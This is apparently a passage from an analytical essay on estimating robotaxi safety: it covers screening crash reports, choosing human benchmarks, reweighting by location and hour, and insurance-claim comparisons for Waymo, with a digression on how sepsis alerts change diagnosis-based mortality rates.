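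They then read the narratives, the short descriptions that companies write for each report. They excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They kept crashes in which a human supervisor had grabbed the wheel at the last moment. They also excluded two incidents whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

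For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the vehicle had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They considered the kind of impact, the damage, the injuries and the reason for any tow, and they counted every crash with an airbag deployment as reportable. A classification was final if two of the three authors agreed on it, and all three discussed the remaining crashes. They judged 80 crashes reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable. Counting the possibly reportable crashes as reportable, which makes the robotaxis look worse, gives 159 crashes, or 22% of the total.

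Judging whether a crash was reportable is subjective, which the paper describes as perhaps its main limitation. It tests the judgments against a separate field in the federal data that shows whether the police were involved. The police were involved in 16% of the crashes judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of those judged reportable, so the judgments track a real difference between crashes.

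These percentages also don't support the paper's conclusion that its count is, if anything, too high. The "not reportable" group is so large that the 16% with police involvement comes to about 92 crashes, slightly more than the 88 or so in the other two groups combined. That makes about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 judged reportable. Police involvement is an imperfect standard too, since an officer may have come because a stalled robotaxi was blocking a lane. But the comparison does show that a stricter or looser reader could have reached a quite different count.

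The next table shows how much this matters for Waymo. The two rows marked "about" rest on the assumption that the police percentages for the whole sample also hold for Waymo's driverless cars.

| Which of Waymo's 372 crashes count | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged reportable | 25 | 0.5 | 88% fewer |
| Judged reportable or possibly reportable (the authors' choice) | 64 | 1.3 | 68% fewer |
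| Police involved | about 83 | 1.7 | 59% fewer |
| Either of the two previous rows | about 113 | 2.3 | 44% fewer |
| All of them | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |

The reduction would disappear only if 203 of the 372 crashes (55%) belonged in the count. The objection about subjectivity therefore gives good reason to doubt the exact figure of 68%, but little reason to doubt that Waymo had fewer crashes of this kind.

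Doyeon Jang repeated the exercise with a language model for *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. The model applied written rules for what a reasonable person would report. On crashes selected to match the IIHS sample, it labelled 26.8% reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. When Jang edited narratives in ways that should have made no difference, such as changing the operator's name, the label changed in about 18% of cases. Even so, a model can read the reports quickly, which matters because Teoh and colleagues consider reading them by hand unsustainable as fleets grow.

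### Towed cars, empty cars and company narratives

Jang found that counting only crashes with an objective mark of severity, such as a towed vehicle, does not work for robotaxis. In the federal files, which ran to August 2026, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Damage is an unlikely explanation, because the automated vehicle is usually standing still when it is hit. A better explanation is that companies tow any car that can't resume driving itself, for example after a knock to a sensor, whereas a human driver would have driven home with the same damage.

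This affects conclusions about how robotaxis crash. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes qualified as severe, and the ratio for sideswipes fell to 0.34.

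Empty cars create a different problem, because a crash with nobody aboard has fewer people to injure. Jang looked at driverless crashes that involved a tow, an airbag or a clear injury, and found that someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similarly severe human crashes. But about half of the driverless cars had nobody aboard. When they had passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes. Counting only occupied driverless cars narrows the gap with human crashes from 37.5 points to 21.8, so empty cars account for about 42% of it. That figure is approximate because only 80 of the driverless crashes involved an occupied car, and trips with passengers may differ in route and speed from trips without them.

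Whether this is an error depends on whether the estimand is the number of people hurt per mile or how well the software drives. An empty car does hurt fewer people, and that benefit is real as long as the empty miles don't add to traffic. But empty seats make the software look safer than it is. As a rough illustration, suppose every Waymo had carried a passenger and injury crashes had risen in proportion, from 28 to 44. Waymo's injury rate would be about 1.04 per million miles, 72% below the benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes are also 82% below the benchmark. This is a good argument for using airbag deployment instead of injuries to measure the driving itself.

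A more basic weakness of the narratives is that the operators write them. Each federal report also has fixed fields for facts such as injuries and airbags, so Jang could check the narratives against those fields. In 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment, the narrative left out the airbag and the model labelled the crash not reportable. The same happened with injuries in 8% of crashes that had one, and with the police in 46% of crashes where the form named a police agency. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by using the fixed field, but omissions about the police may help explain why so many of their "not reportable" crashes had police involvement. Companies also redact the narratives, sometimes entirely.

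The wording of the narratives matters as well as what they omit. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. The model was told to ignore fault and judge from the geometry of the contact, but it reached the same answer from the narratives in only seven of these crashes. Jang therefore used the contact fields to estimate how often robotaxis strike other vehicles.

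### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Even with perfect records, a researcher can divide the wrong count by the miles. Waymo illustrates the error with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100 miles, so the rate per driver is one per 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and then collides with a car outside its fleet, the company records one crash and 100 miles, because it doesn't count the other car's mileage. The robotaxi has crashed exactly as often as each human driver, but comparing its one crash per 100 miles with the 0.5 makes it look twice as dangerous.

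A fair comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, on the human side. In 2022, US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi that drove exactly as well as the average American would look 78% worse if a researcher compared it with the crash rate. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list crashes but not vehicles.

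The number of injured people per mile falls as a robotaxi fleet grows, even if the driving stays the same, because when two of the fleet's cars collide, its mileage includes both cars but each injured person counts only once. The federal form also gives only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt.

### How an alert changes who counts as septic

In hospitals, the denominator is usually the unstable quantity. A sepsis alert flags patients who might have sepsis, so doctors diagnose more cases, and the extra ones tend to be milder cases that they used to miss. Suppose a hospital has 20,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 are diagnosed with sepsis. After it installs an alert, doctors diagnose 200 more people, four of whom die, as they would have without the alert.

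| | Before the alert | After the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients labelled septic | 1,000, of whom 100 die (10.0%) | 1,200, of whom 104 die (8.7%) |
| All other patients | 19,000, of whom 190 die (1.00%) | 18,800, of whom 186 die (0.99%) |
| All patients | 20,000, of whom 290 die (1.45%) | 20,000, of whom 290 die (1.45%) |

Sepsis mortality falls by 1.3 percentage points even though no lives were saved. Mortality among the other patients also falls slightly, because the 200 patients relabelled as having sepsis were sicker than the non-sepsis patients who kept their original label. If all 200 had survived, sepsis mortality would have fallen to 8.3%.

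*An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports such a shift after a group of wards adopted an AI system. Among hospital stays that included at least one of these wards, the share with a sepsis code rose by 71%, from 2.62% to 4.48%. In wards without the system, it rose only from 0.64% to 0.78%. The researchers also ran an algorithm over the records as a rough measure of how much sepsis there really was. It flagged 9.23% of the stays before adoption and 9.24% after, so the estimated amount of sepsis hardly changed.

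The researchers present the extra codes as better documentation, and they may be right, since doctors often fail to code sepsis. But extra codes distort the death rate just as much when they are accurate. If the added patients died half as often as those doctors would have coded anyway, the death rate among patients with a sepsis code would fall by about 21% even if no lives were saved.

The same thing happens without AI. After hospitals in Queensland, Australia, introduced a standard procedure for children with suspected sepsis, diagnoses there rose 48%, from 819 to 1,211. In hospitals without the procedure, they rose 24%, from 236 to 293. *Patient and economic impact of implementing a paediatric sepsis pathway* cautions that some of the added children may have been less ill, but it also reports that the rate of admission to intensive care stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the mix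 of severity didn't change much. Checking whether that rate changes would be useful in any study of a sepsis alert.

In England, the health service changed its rules for coding sepsis in 2017 and again in 2018. Some hospitals then reported higher sepsis mortality and others reported lower, in some cases while they were running programmes to improve care. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* analysed more than a million hospital episodes and found that the mix of patients with sepsis as their main diagnosis had changed significantly after the first set of new rules. A hospital that had launched a sepsis alert around that time and saw its mortality fall could easily have credited the alert.

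The same question applies to COMPOSER, the UC San Diego alert, because its headline result is a death rate among sepsis patients. Of its 1,152 patients, about 109 died, a rate of 9.5%. If about 190 of the patients, or one in six, were extra mild cases who all survived, the death rate among the rest would have been 11.4%, the rate the researchers forecast for a department with no alert. That would explain the whole effect, but this calculation doesn't show that it happened.

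### Outcomes that don't depend on the label

Counting sepsis deaths per 1,000 hospital patients, instead of per diagnosed patient, brings the opposite bias. *Epidemiology and outcomes of septic shock in Japan* reports both measures from a national claims database. For sepsis without shock, the death rate among diagnosed patients fell from 26.0% in 2010 to 18.0% in 2020, while deaths per 1,000 inpatients rose from 7.0 to 8.2. Dividing the second measure by the first shows that diagnoses rose from about 27 to about 46 per 1,000 inpatients. When doctors label more people, the death rate among the labelled usually falls, but the number of labelled people who die can only rise. Care may have improved in those ten years, and the yearly decline in the death rate persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and treatment, but we can't tell how much it improved from either trend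 alone.

Counting deaths from any cause among all patients avoids both biases, because nobody has to decide who had sepsis. For example, the main outcome of SCREEN, a randomized trial of a sepsis alert on 45 hospital wards, is death in hospital from any cause within 90 days among ward patients with or without a sepsis diagnosis (*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*).

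Another option is to define sepsis with a fixed rule and apply it to records from before and after the alert was introduced. This removes the effect of changes in coding habits, but an alert can also change the records themselves. Many definitions of sepsis rely on blood tests and antibiotic orders, and a nurse who gets an alert is more likely to ask for both. In the study of the AI system, the sepsis rate under a fixed rule was steady for stays that included the wards with the system. For stays spent entirely in those wards, it rose from 4.28% to 5.16%, while in the comparison wards it fell from 4.24% to 3.67%. Either the wards with the system really had more septic patients, or the system led staff to record more signs of sepsis.

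Counting everybody's deaths makes the alert's effect harder to detect, because sepsis is a small part of the total. At the hospital in the table, an alert with COMPOSER's reported effect would prevent 19 of the 290 deaths a year. Chance alone typically moves a count of 290 by about 17 in either direction, so a single hospital could prevent those 19 deaths and be unable to show it.

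## Robotaxi crash rates against adjusted human benchmarks

Screening the crash reports makes the two crash counts comparable, but robotaxis and people still drive in different places and at different times. Waymo's cars follow rider demand, which is often downtown or late in the evening, while people drive more in residential areas and in the daytime. Standardization corrects for this by reweighting the human crash rate to match the robotaxis' mix of places or times.

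### How the reweighting works

Chen and colleagues divide a county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, or half a square mile. In each cell they calculate r, the human crash rate, by dividing the number of crashed vehicles in police records by the miles that people drove there. They then average these rates, weighting each one by w, the robotaxi miles in that cell:

adjusted benchmark = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

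The adjusted human benchmark is the crash rate that human drivers would have had if they had spread their miles over the county as the robotaxis did, while crashing at their usual rate in each geographic cell.

| | Residential cell | Downtown cell | Whole city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human miles (millions) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human crashes | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 2 | 6 | 2.8 |
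| Robotaxi miles (millions) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Crashes expected on those miles at human rates | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Robotaxi crashes | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The robotaxis have one crash per million miles, which is 64% below the city's human rate of 2.8. But people driving the same ten million miles would have had 40 crashes, so the adjusted benchmark is 4.0 per million miles and the reduction is 75%. The adjustment can also lower the benchmark. If the robotaxis had driven nine million of their ten million miles in the residential cell, it would have been 2.4.

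The method needs human traffic data for every cell where robotaxis drive. Only about 0.01% of Waymo's driverless miles fell in cells without such data, and Chen and colleagues dropped those miles. The federal road-by-road counts also leave out local streets, so Chen and colleagues scale the counted miles up to match the county's total. This assigns too few miles to cells with many small streets and too many to busy cells, which makes the human crash rate in busy cells look too low. Since Waymo concentrates its driving in busy cells, the error probably makes its cars look worse against the human benchmark.

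For injury crashes, the reweighting raised the human benchmark by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. For crashes with a serious or fatal injury, it raised the benchmark by 47% in San Francisco but left it unchanged in Los Angeles, perhaps because crowded streets there produce many slow collisions. The size of the increase also depends on which streets a fleet uses. Waymo's first fleet in Arizona stayed in the suburb of Chandler, where the reweighting raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes by 1%. The later fleet also covered downtown Phoenix and Scottsdale, and the increase was 14%. A company therefore has to recalculate its benchmark whenever its service area expands.

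### Waymo's results, from 7 million to 271 million miles

Waymo's own researchers have produced most of the published comparisons. In 2024, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared the first 7.1 million driverless miles with county-level benchmarks that were not reweighted by cell. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises the results as 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes for Waymo. In 2025, the same team extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, used the reweighted benchmarks and split the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

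That pattern has held as the mileage has grown almost fivefold. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes through June 2026 than the adjusted benchmark, or about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023. The table shows some of the crash types.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
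| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo's crash reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, which the driver in front can do little to prevent. This is evidence that the overall reduction is at least partly real, because a crash count that was too low or a benchmark that was too high across the board would produce roughly the same reduction for every type of crash. In the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often (confidence interval from 65% less to 3% more). Reweighting could also make the reductions uneven, because it applies one multiplier to streets with different kinds of crash, but it is hard to see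 how it could produce a difference this large.

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, a difference of 55, which implies three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because of chance variation in the count of three alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report says so, and marks the status as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

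When Waymo started its public safety site in September 2024, it compared its cars with the average driver in each county. It switched to reweighted benchmarks the following month, and its release notes show how this changed the benchmark (Waymo, 2025).

| Outcome | County benchmark per million miles | Reweighted benchmark | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injury crashes | 2.97 | 3.84 | 29% |
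| Airbag crashes | 1.45 | 1.71 | 18% |
| Police-reported crashes | 4.72 | 5.77 | 22% |

If reweighting still raises the injury-crash benchmark by about 29%, today's benchmark of 3.77 would be 2.92 without it, and Waymo's reduction would be 77% instead of 82%. For airbag crashes, the reduction would be 79% instead of 82%. Reweighting therefore accounts for much less of the reduction than Waymo's driving does. In the same release, Waymo also added crashes in which somebody reported an injury of unknown severity, which counted against it.

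### Adding the hour and the day

Until recently, nobody had the mileage data to adjust human benchmarks for time of day outside San Francisco. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined state crash records for 2023 with hourly traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic-data company, to build human benchmarks for the counties containing Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared these benchmarks with Waymo's crash rates over 127 million driverless miles through September 2025.

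Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., at 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on the county and the type of crash. People do 1.5% of their driving in those hours. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, the company's cars do about four times that share, or roughly 6%. If the human crash rate in those hours is four times the average, the extra overnight driving alone raises the appropriate benchmark by about 14%.

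Scanlon and colleagues found that adjusting for location, hour and day together raises the human benchmark to 1.41 to 1.71 times its unadjusted value. The table shows the reductions they report and what each would be without the adjustment. Since the multiplier for each outcome lies somewhere in that range, I calculated the unadjusted reductions using both 1.41 and 1.71.

| Outcome | Reported reduction (95% interval) | Without the adjustment, if the multiplier is 1.41 | Without the adjustment, if it is 1.71 |
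| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 82% (77% to 88%) | 75% | 69% |
| Airbag deployment | 86% (80% to 93%) | 80% | 76% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% (78% to 100%) | 86% | 83% |

The adjustment favours Waymo because its cars drive more in the places and hours where people crash most, which raises the human benchmark but leaves Waymo's crash rate unchanged. The correction is legitimate, and it would have made Waymo look worse in its early months in San Francisco, when its cars stayed in a quiet neighbourhood.

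People crash so much at 2 a.m. partly because of hazards that also endanger a robotaxi, such as darkness and drunk drivers in other cars, and partly because the person at the wheel is drunk or exhausted, which never applies to a robotaxi. The adjusted benchmark includes both, so it is right for comparing Waymo with the people who actually drive at that hour. It is too high if the passenger would otherwise have gone home with a sober ride-hail driver. This matters a lot to the total, because 189 of the 359 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided in this study would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

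The study and Waymo's website also seem to use different benchmarks. An 82% reduction that amounts to those 359 crashes implies about 438 expected crashes, or 3.45 per million miles. The website's benchmark is higher, at 3.77, even though it does not adjust for time of day. This is probably because the study does not adjust for unreported crashes. Removing that adjustment from the 2024 county benchmark gives 2.97 × 0.68 = 2.02, and multiplying by 1.71 gives 3.45. If this is right, the study's 82% is the more conservative figure, since the website's would be 74% without the adjustment.

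### The insurers' study, city by city

The study by Teoh and colleagues for the insurer-funded IIHS is the main outside check on Waymo's results. It compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways for both. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, based on 14 Waymo injury crashes.

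The 81% reduction leaves out seven Waymo crashes for which the federal report listed the injury severity as unknown. Waymo's method counts such crashes if the narrative mentions an injury. Including all seven, along with the human crashes of unknown severity, lowers the reduction to about 75%.

The IIHS study doesn't reweight by cell or by hour, and its overall human rate combines cities in different proportions from Waymo's mileage. Los Angeles supplied 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's, while Phoenix supplied 56% of Waymo's. The study's city figures are detailed enough to standardize the human rate to Waymo's distribution of miles across cities.

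| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Human crashes per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 4.63 | 130.7 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 2.40 | 38.4 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 4.01 | 20.7 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.48 | 1.9 |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 3.84 after reweighting | 191.8 |

Matching on city lowers the human benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and changes Waymo's reduction from 68% to 67%. For injury crashes, the reduction changes from 81% to 80%. Matching on year as well as city gives a 69% reduction in police-reportable crashes. The mix of cities therefore has little effect on these estimates, but matching on city doesn't account for differences within each city.

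Those remaining differences probably make the IIHS figure too low. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes, which is consistent with Waymo doing more of its driving at night. Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this because they lacked mileage by hour. Applying even the smallest multiplier from Scanlon and colleagues would raise the IIHS figure from 68% to 77%, although that multiplier is for county averages and the IIHS benchmark covers wider urban areas.

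### Why the San Francisco figures differ

The two sets of results look furthest apart in San Francisco, where Waymo's crash rate is 35% below that of human drivers in the IIHS study and 90% below in Waymo's own results. Much of this gap arises because the 35% refers to police-reportable crashes and the 90% to injury crashes. For injury crashes, the IIHS data show 0.31 per million miles for Waymo, 76% below the human rate of 1.28.

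The 35% reduction is also uncertain. It is based on 25 Waymo crashes, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 4% to 58%. The federal estimate of human mileage in the San Francisco area rose 29% in 2024 while crashes fell slightly, and Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting. If the mileage estimate had stayed at its 2023 level, the reduction would be 41%.

California police records also omit many crashes that damaged only property. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the recorded human crashes involved an injury, compared with 44% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix, where police record crashes with less damage. If San Francisco had recorded property damage as fully as Los Angeles, Waymo's crash reduction there would be about 47%. Waymo said it removed police-reported crashes from its main page in 2025 because of this gap.

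The remaining gap is 76% against 90% for injury crashes. Waymo's rate is 0.31 in one source and 0.67 in the other, and screening explains most of that difference. Teoh and colleagues excluded the 42% of injury crashes in their sample that seemed too minor to report, and they listed injuries of unknown severity separately. Restoring both groups raises their count of Waymo injury crashes across all cities from 14 to about 36, or 0.7 per million miles, close to Waymo's own overall figure. The San Francisco rate of 0.31 is also based on only five crashes, and its interval extends to 0.73.

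The human rate differs far more, at 1.28 in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's data, a factor of 5.2. The table starts with Waymo's published benchmarks for injury crashes and removes their two adjustments, first the allowance for unreported crashes and then the reweighting by cell, using the multipliers that Chen and colleagues calculated in 2024.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without unreported crashes | Also without reweighting | IIHS human rate |
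| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.26 | 1.75 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 3.31 | 1.28 |

The underlying human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark is lower than the IIHS rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so Waymo doesn't inflate its benchmarks everywhere. In San Francisco, it is still 2.6 times higher than the IIHS rate after both adjustments are removed.

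The best explanation for the remaining difference is the area each study covered. Chen and colleagues measured crashes in San Francisco County, which is just the city. The IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay where Waymo's driverless cars were not operating. The 2022 rates for all police-reported crashes support this explanation. In Phoenix, the county rate from Chen and colleagues (4.31) is almost the same as the IIHS rate for the urban area (4.21), but in San Francisco the rates are 5.86 and 2.55. If the difference came from the two teams' methods, the Phoenix rates should differ as well.

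Using the city rate also changes the 35% figure. Waymo's rate of 1.56 police-reportable crashes per million miles is 73% below 5.86 and 81% below the reweighted 8.08.

No independent group has calculated a human crash rate for the city alone from the mileage data that IIHS used. Teoh and colleagues thought this would take a lot of time and require assumptions about how the mileage tables fit together. If the estimate of miles driven on San Francisco's streets is too low, the city's human crash rate and Waymo's advantage are both overstated. It is also unclear how well the 6.71 figure fits Waymo's present service. Waymo labels its 82.4 million miles there "San Francisco Bay Area" but labels the crash rates "San Francisco", and people probably crash less often per mile in the suburbs than downtown. Waymo publishes its miles cell by cell, so an outside researcher could check the fit.

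San Francisco has 30% of Waymo's miles but accounts for about 498 (59%) of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it has avoided, so the overall result depends heavily on the human crash rate assumed there. A harsh test is to replace that rate with the IIHS figure of 1.28, raised to 1.88 to allow for unreported crashes. This lowers Waymo's reduction in San Francisco from 90% to 64% and its overall reduction from 82% to 71%.

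### What the benchmarks still leave out

Weather remains unadjusted. With the 6% error assumed earlier for weather that Waymo avoids, its injury reduction would be 81% instead of 82%.

Streets within a cell also differ in risk. Half a square mile can contain both a fast arterial road and a quiet lane, but the benchmark assigns the same risk to a mile on either. Chen and colleagues expect large cells to pull the adjusted benchmark back towards the county average, which would understate the risk Waymo's cars face. This is true only if the cars drive disproportionately on the riskier streets within a cell, as they do in the riskier cells within a county.

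The IIHS data give some reason for doubt. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's were on roads with limits above 45, where at least 20% of the human crashes happened. The speed limit is unknown for nearly a quarter of the human crashes, and these shares can't be converted into rates without mileage by speed limit. But if Waymo's cars choose slower streets than people driving through the same neighbourhood, they would have fewer severe crashes for that reason alone.

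Vehicle age probably matters more than weather. Waymo's cars are recent models, while the benchmark includes every passenger vehicle on the road, many of them without automatic emergency braking. In an insurance study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over about 25 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Those two figures imply that people in the newer cars had roughly 20% fewer injury claims than people in general. If the same were true of injury crashes, Waymo's benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 3.0, and its reduction from 82% to 78%. With the weather correction as well, the reduction would be 76%. The 20% is rough, because the two claim figures are rounded to whole percentages, and owners of newer cars may also be more careful drivers.

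### The critics' case and the replies

Sceptics such as the transport writer David Zipper argue that the evidence does not yet show robotaxis are safer than human drivers. One reason for doubt is that Waymo employees wrote most of the studies. The company chose the outcomes, the cells and the allowance for unreported crashes. It also took police-reported crashes off its main page, and these had shown a smaller reduction than injury crashes in its first large study.

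Waymo replies that journals have peer-reviewed the methods, that the crash counts come from federal reports, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The downloads still include the police-reported results. The IIHS study is a stronger reply because its researchers made their own choices and still found a large reduction.

The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo, however. It uses the company's mileage figures, and two of its three authors helped write a checklist for such studies with Waymo's researchers. The checklist is a minor concern, since experts in a small field often work together. As for the mileage, Waymo would have to have overstated it about threefold to account for the whole difference the study found.

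Critics can also say that the average human driver is a low bar. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi "safe", because the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They consider it equally legitimate to compare robotaxis with actual human driving or with good human driving. Waymo says the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring how its service changes the status quo, and that there is too little public data on the mileage of taxis, ride-hail cars or sober drivers to use them as benchmarks instead. The choice of driver needs its own evidence, which the next section covers. So does the question of deaths, which are still too rare to compare.

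Another objection is that Waymo's results come from one company's cars in a few cities. Teoh and colleagues accept this and say their results may not apply even to places Waymo enters later. They want every operator to report mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. A city could then standardize a new operator's crash rate within months of its arrival, instead of relying on whatever the operator chose to publish.

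## Which drivers to compare with, and matched studies of crashes

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to the average person driving on the same streets. Comparing with different drivers would give a different percentage, and both could be correct, because the comparator is part of the estimand. The comparator represents what would have happened without the robotaxi, which depends on whose driving the robotaxi replaces. Four comparators come up repeatedly in arguments about robotaxis.

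| Comparator | Question it suits | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All local drivers | Would crashes fall if robotaxis replaced a typical slice of today's driving? | Robotaxi riders may not be giving up typical driving |
| Drivers of recent car models | Does the automation add anything to what a new car already provides? | People who own new cars may drive differently |
| Professional ride-hail and taxi drivers | Should a city let robotaxis compete with its taxis and Ubers? | Few cities publish both crashes and miles for these drivers |
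| An attentive, unimpaired driver | Does the software drive as well as a good human driver? | Nobody records how many miles people drive attentively |

### Arguments over the four comparators

Waymo compares itself with all local drivers to measure its effect on the status quo, as researchers did when electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking were new.

Critics reply that the status quo is the wrong benchmark if robotaxi riders would otherwise have called an Uber. Anthony Perez, a Waymo policy manager, told Streetsblog (2026) that the company wants to get people out of their personal cars. Streetsblog objected that Waymo had offered no proof that this was happening. Nobody has measured how many robotaxi miles replace miles in personal cars. If half of the replaced miles would have been in ride-hail cars and half in riders' own cars, the right benchmark would be the average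 of the two groups' crash rates.

Comparing robotaxis with recent human-driven models separates the software's effect on safety from the car's. But someone who leaves a 12-year-old car at home and takes a robotaxi benefits from both, so the average car is the better comparison for that trip.

The attentive driver is the hardest of the four to measure. Waymo uses its own version, called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on the conflict), to test how well its software avoids collisions. It can't calculate a crash rate for this driver, because people drift in and out of attention and no mileage data record when they do. Published figures imply that attentive, sober people would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver to match Waymo. That would be difficult, since paying attention does little to prevent being hit from behind.

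Some critics want an even stricter standard. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a Santa Monica elementary school, causing minor injuries. The company argued that the crash demonstrated the safety benefit of its software, and many of its defenders said a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), Philip Koopman thinks the right comparison is with a "careful and competent" driver, who would have slowed down on seeing the double-parked cars and the crossing guard, before any child ran out. Unlike NIEON, which tests how fast a driver reacts, Koopman's standard also covers whether the driver anticipated the danger.

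Changing Lanes, a newsletter that favours automated driving, sympathises with Koopman's standard but sees two serious problems with it. First, nobody has written down in advance how careful a car must be, so after any crash a critic can say that it should have gone slower. The newsletter answers that some places, such as school zones at drop-off time, are obvious enough to write rules for. Second, delaying robotaxis until they meet the higher standard leaves drunk and exhausted people driving in the meantime. The newsletter answers that this argument would justify deploying any system that beats the average, however it behaved around children.

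Koopman's standard has the same drawback as NIEON for studying crash rates, because nobody knows how often careful and competent people crash per mile. It is more useful for judging individual crashes.

### Liability claims

Insurers know which car each policy covers, so their records allow a comparison with recent models. The Swiss Re and Waymo study mentioned earlier (Di Lillo et al., 2024) used third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the party they hold responsible for damage or an injury. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles. The table shows how many claims human drivers would have had over the same distance, calculated from the published percentages.

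| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected, all cars | Reduction | Expected, recent models | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage | 9 | about 75 | 88% | about 64 | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | about 25 | 92% | about 20 | 90% |

Comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent-model cars lowers its estimated reduction in injury claims by only two percentage points. Chance matters more, because with only two injury claims, the reduction relative to those drivers could be anywhere from about 64% to 99%.

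Claims are also a rough proxy for fault. If another driver rear-ends a robotaxi at a red light, the crash counts in Waymo's statistics but should not produce a claim against Waymo. Jang counted 648 Waymo crashes in federal reports over about 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million, while the insurance study had 0.43 claims per million. There was therefore about one claim for every thirteen reported crashes, although the two counts cover different periods.

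The proxy could be wrong in either direction. A large company might pay a doubtful claim to avoid a lawsuit, which would make its cars look worse. But Waymo's cars record their surroundings, and Waymo could use the recordings to defeat claims that an ordinary driver with no camera would lose. That would make Waymo look safer than it is, and we can't tell from the study's totals how often this happens.

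Di Lillo and colleagues adjusted the human claim rates by ZIP code to match where Waymo drives. This uses the same idea as the reweighting by map cell described earlier, but it has a weakness particular to insurance. Jang points out that standard insurance pricing assumes that where people drive reflects where they live. If many of the drivers who crash downtown live in the suburbs, the claim rate of downtown residents is a poor guide to the risk on downtown streets.

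### New York's for-hire drivers

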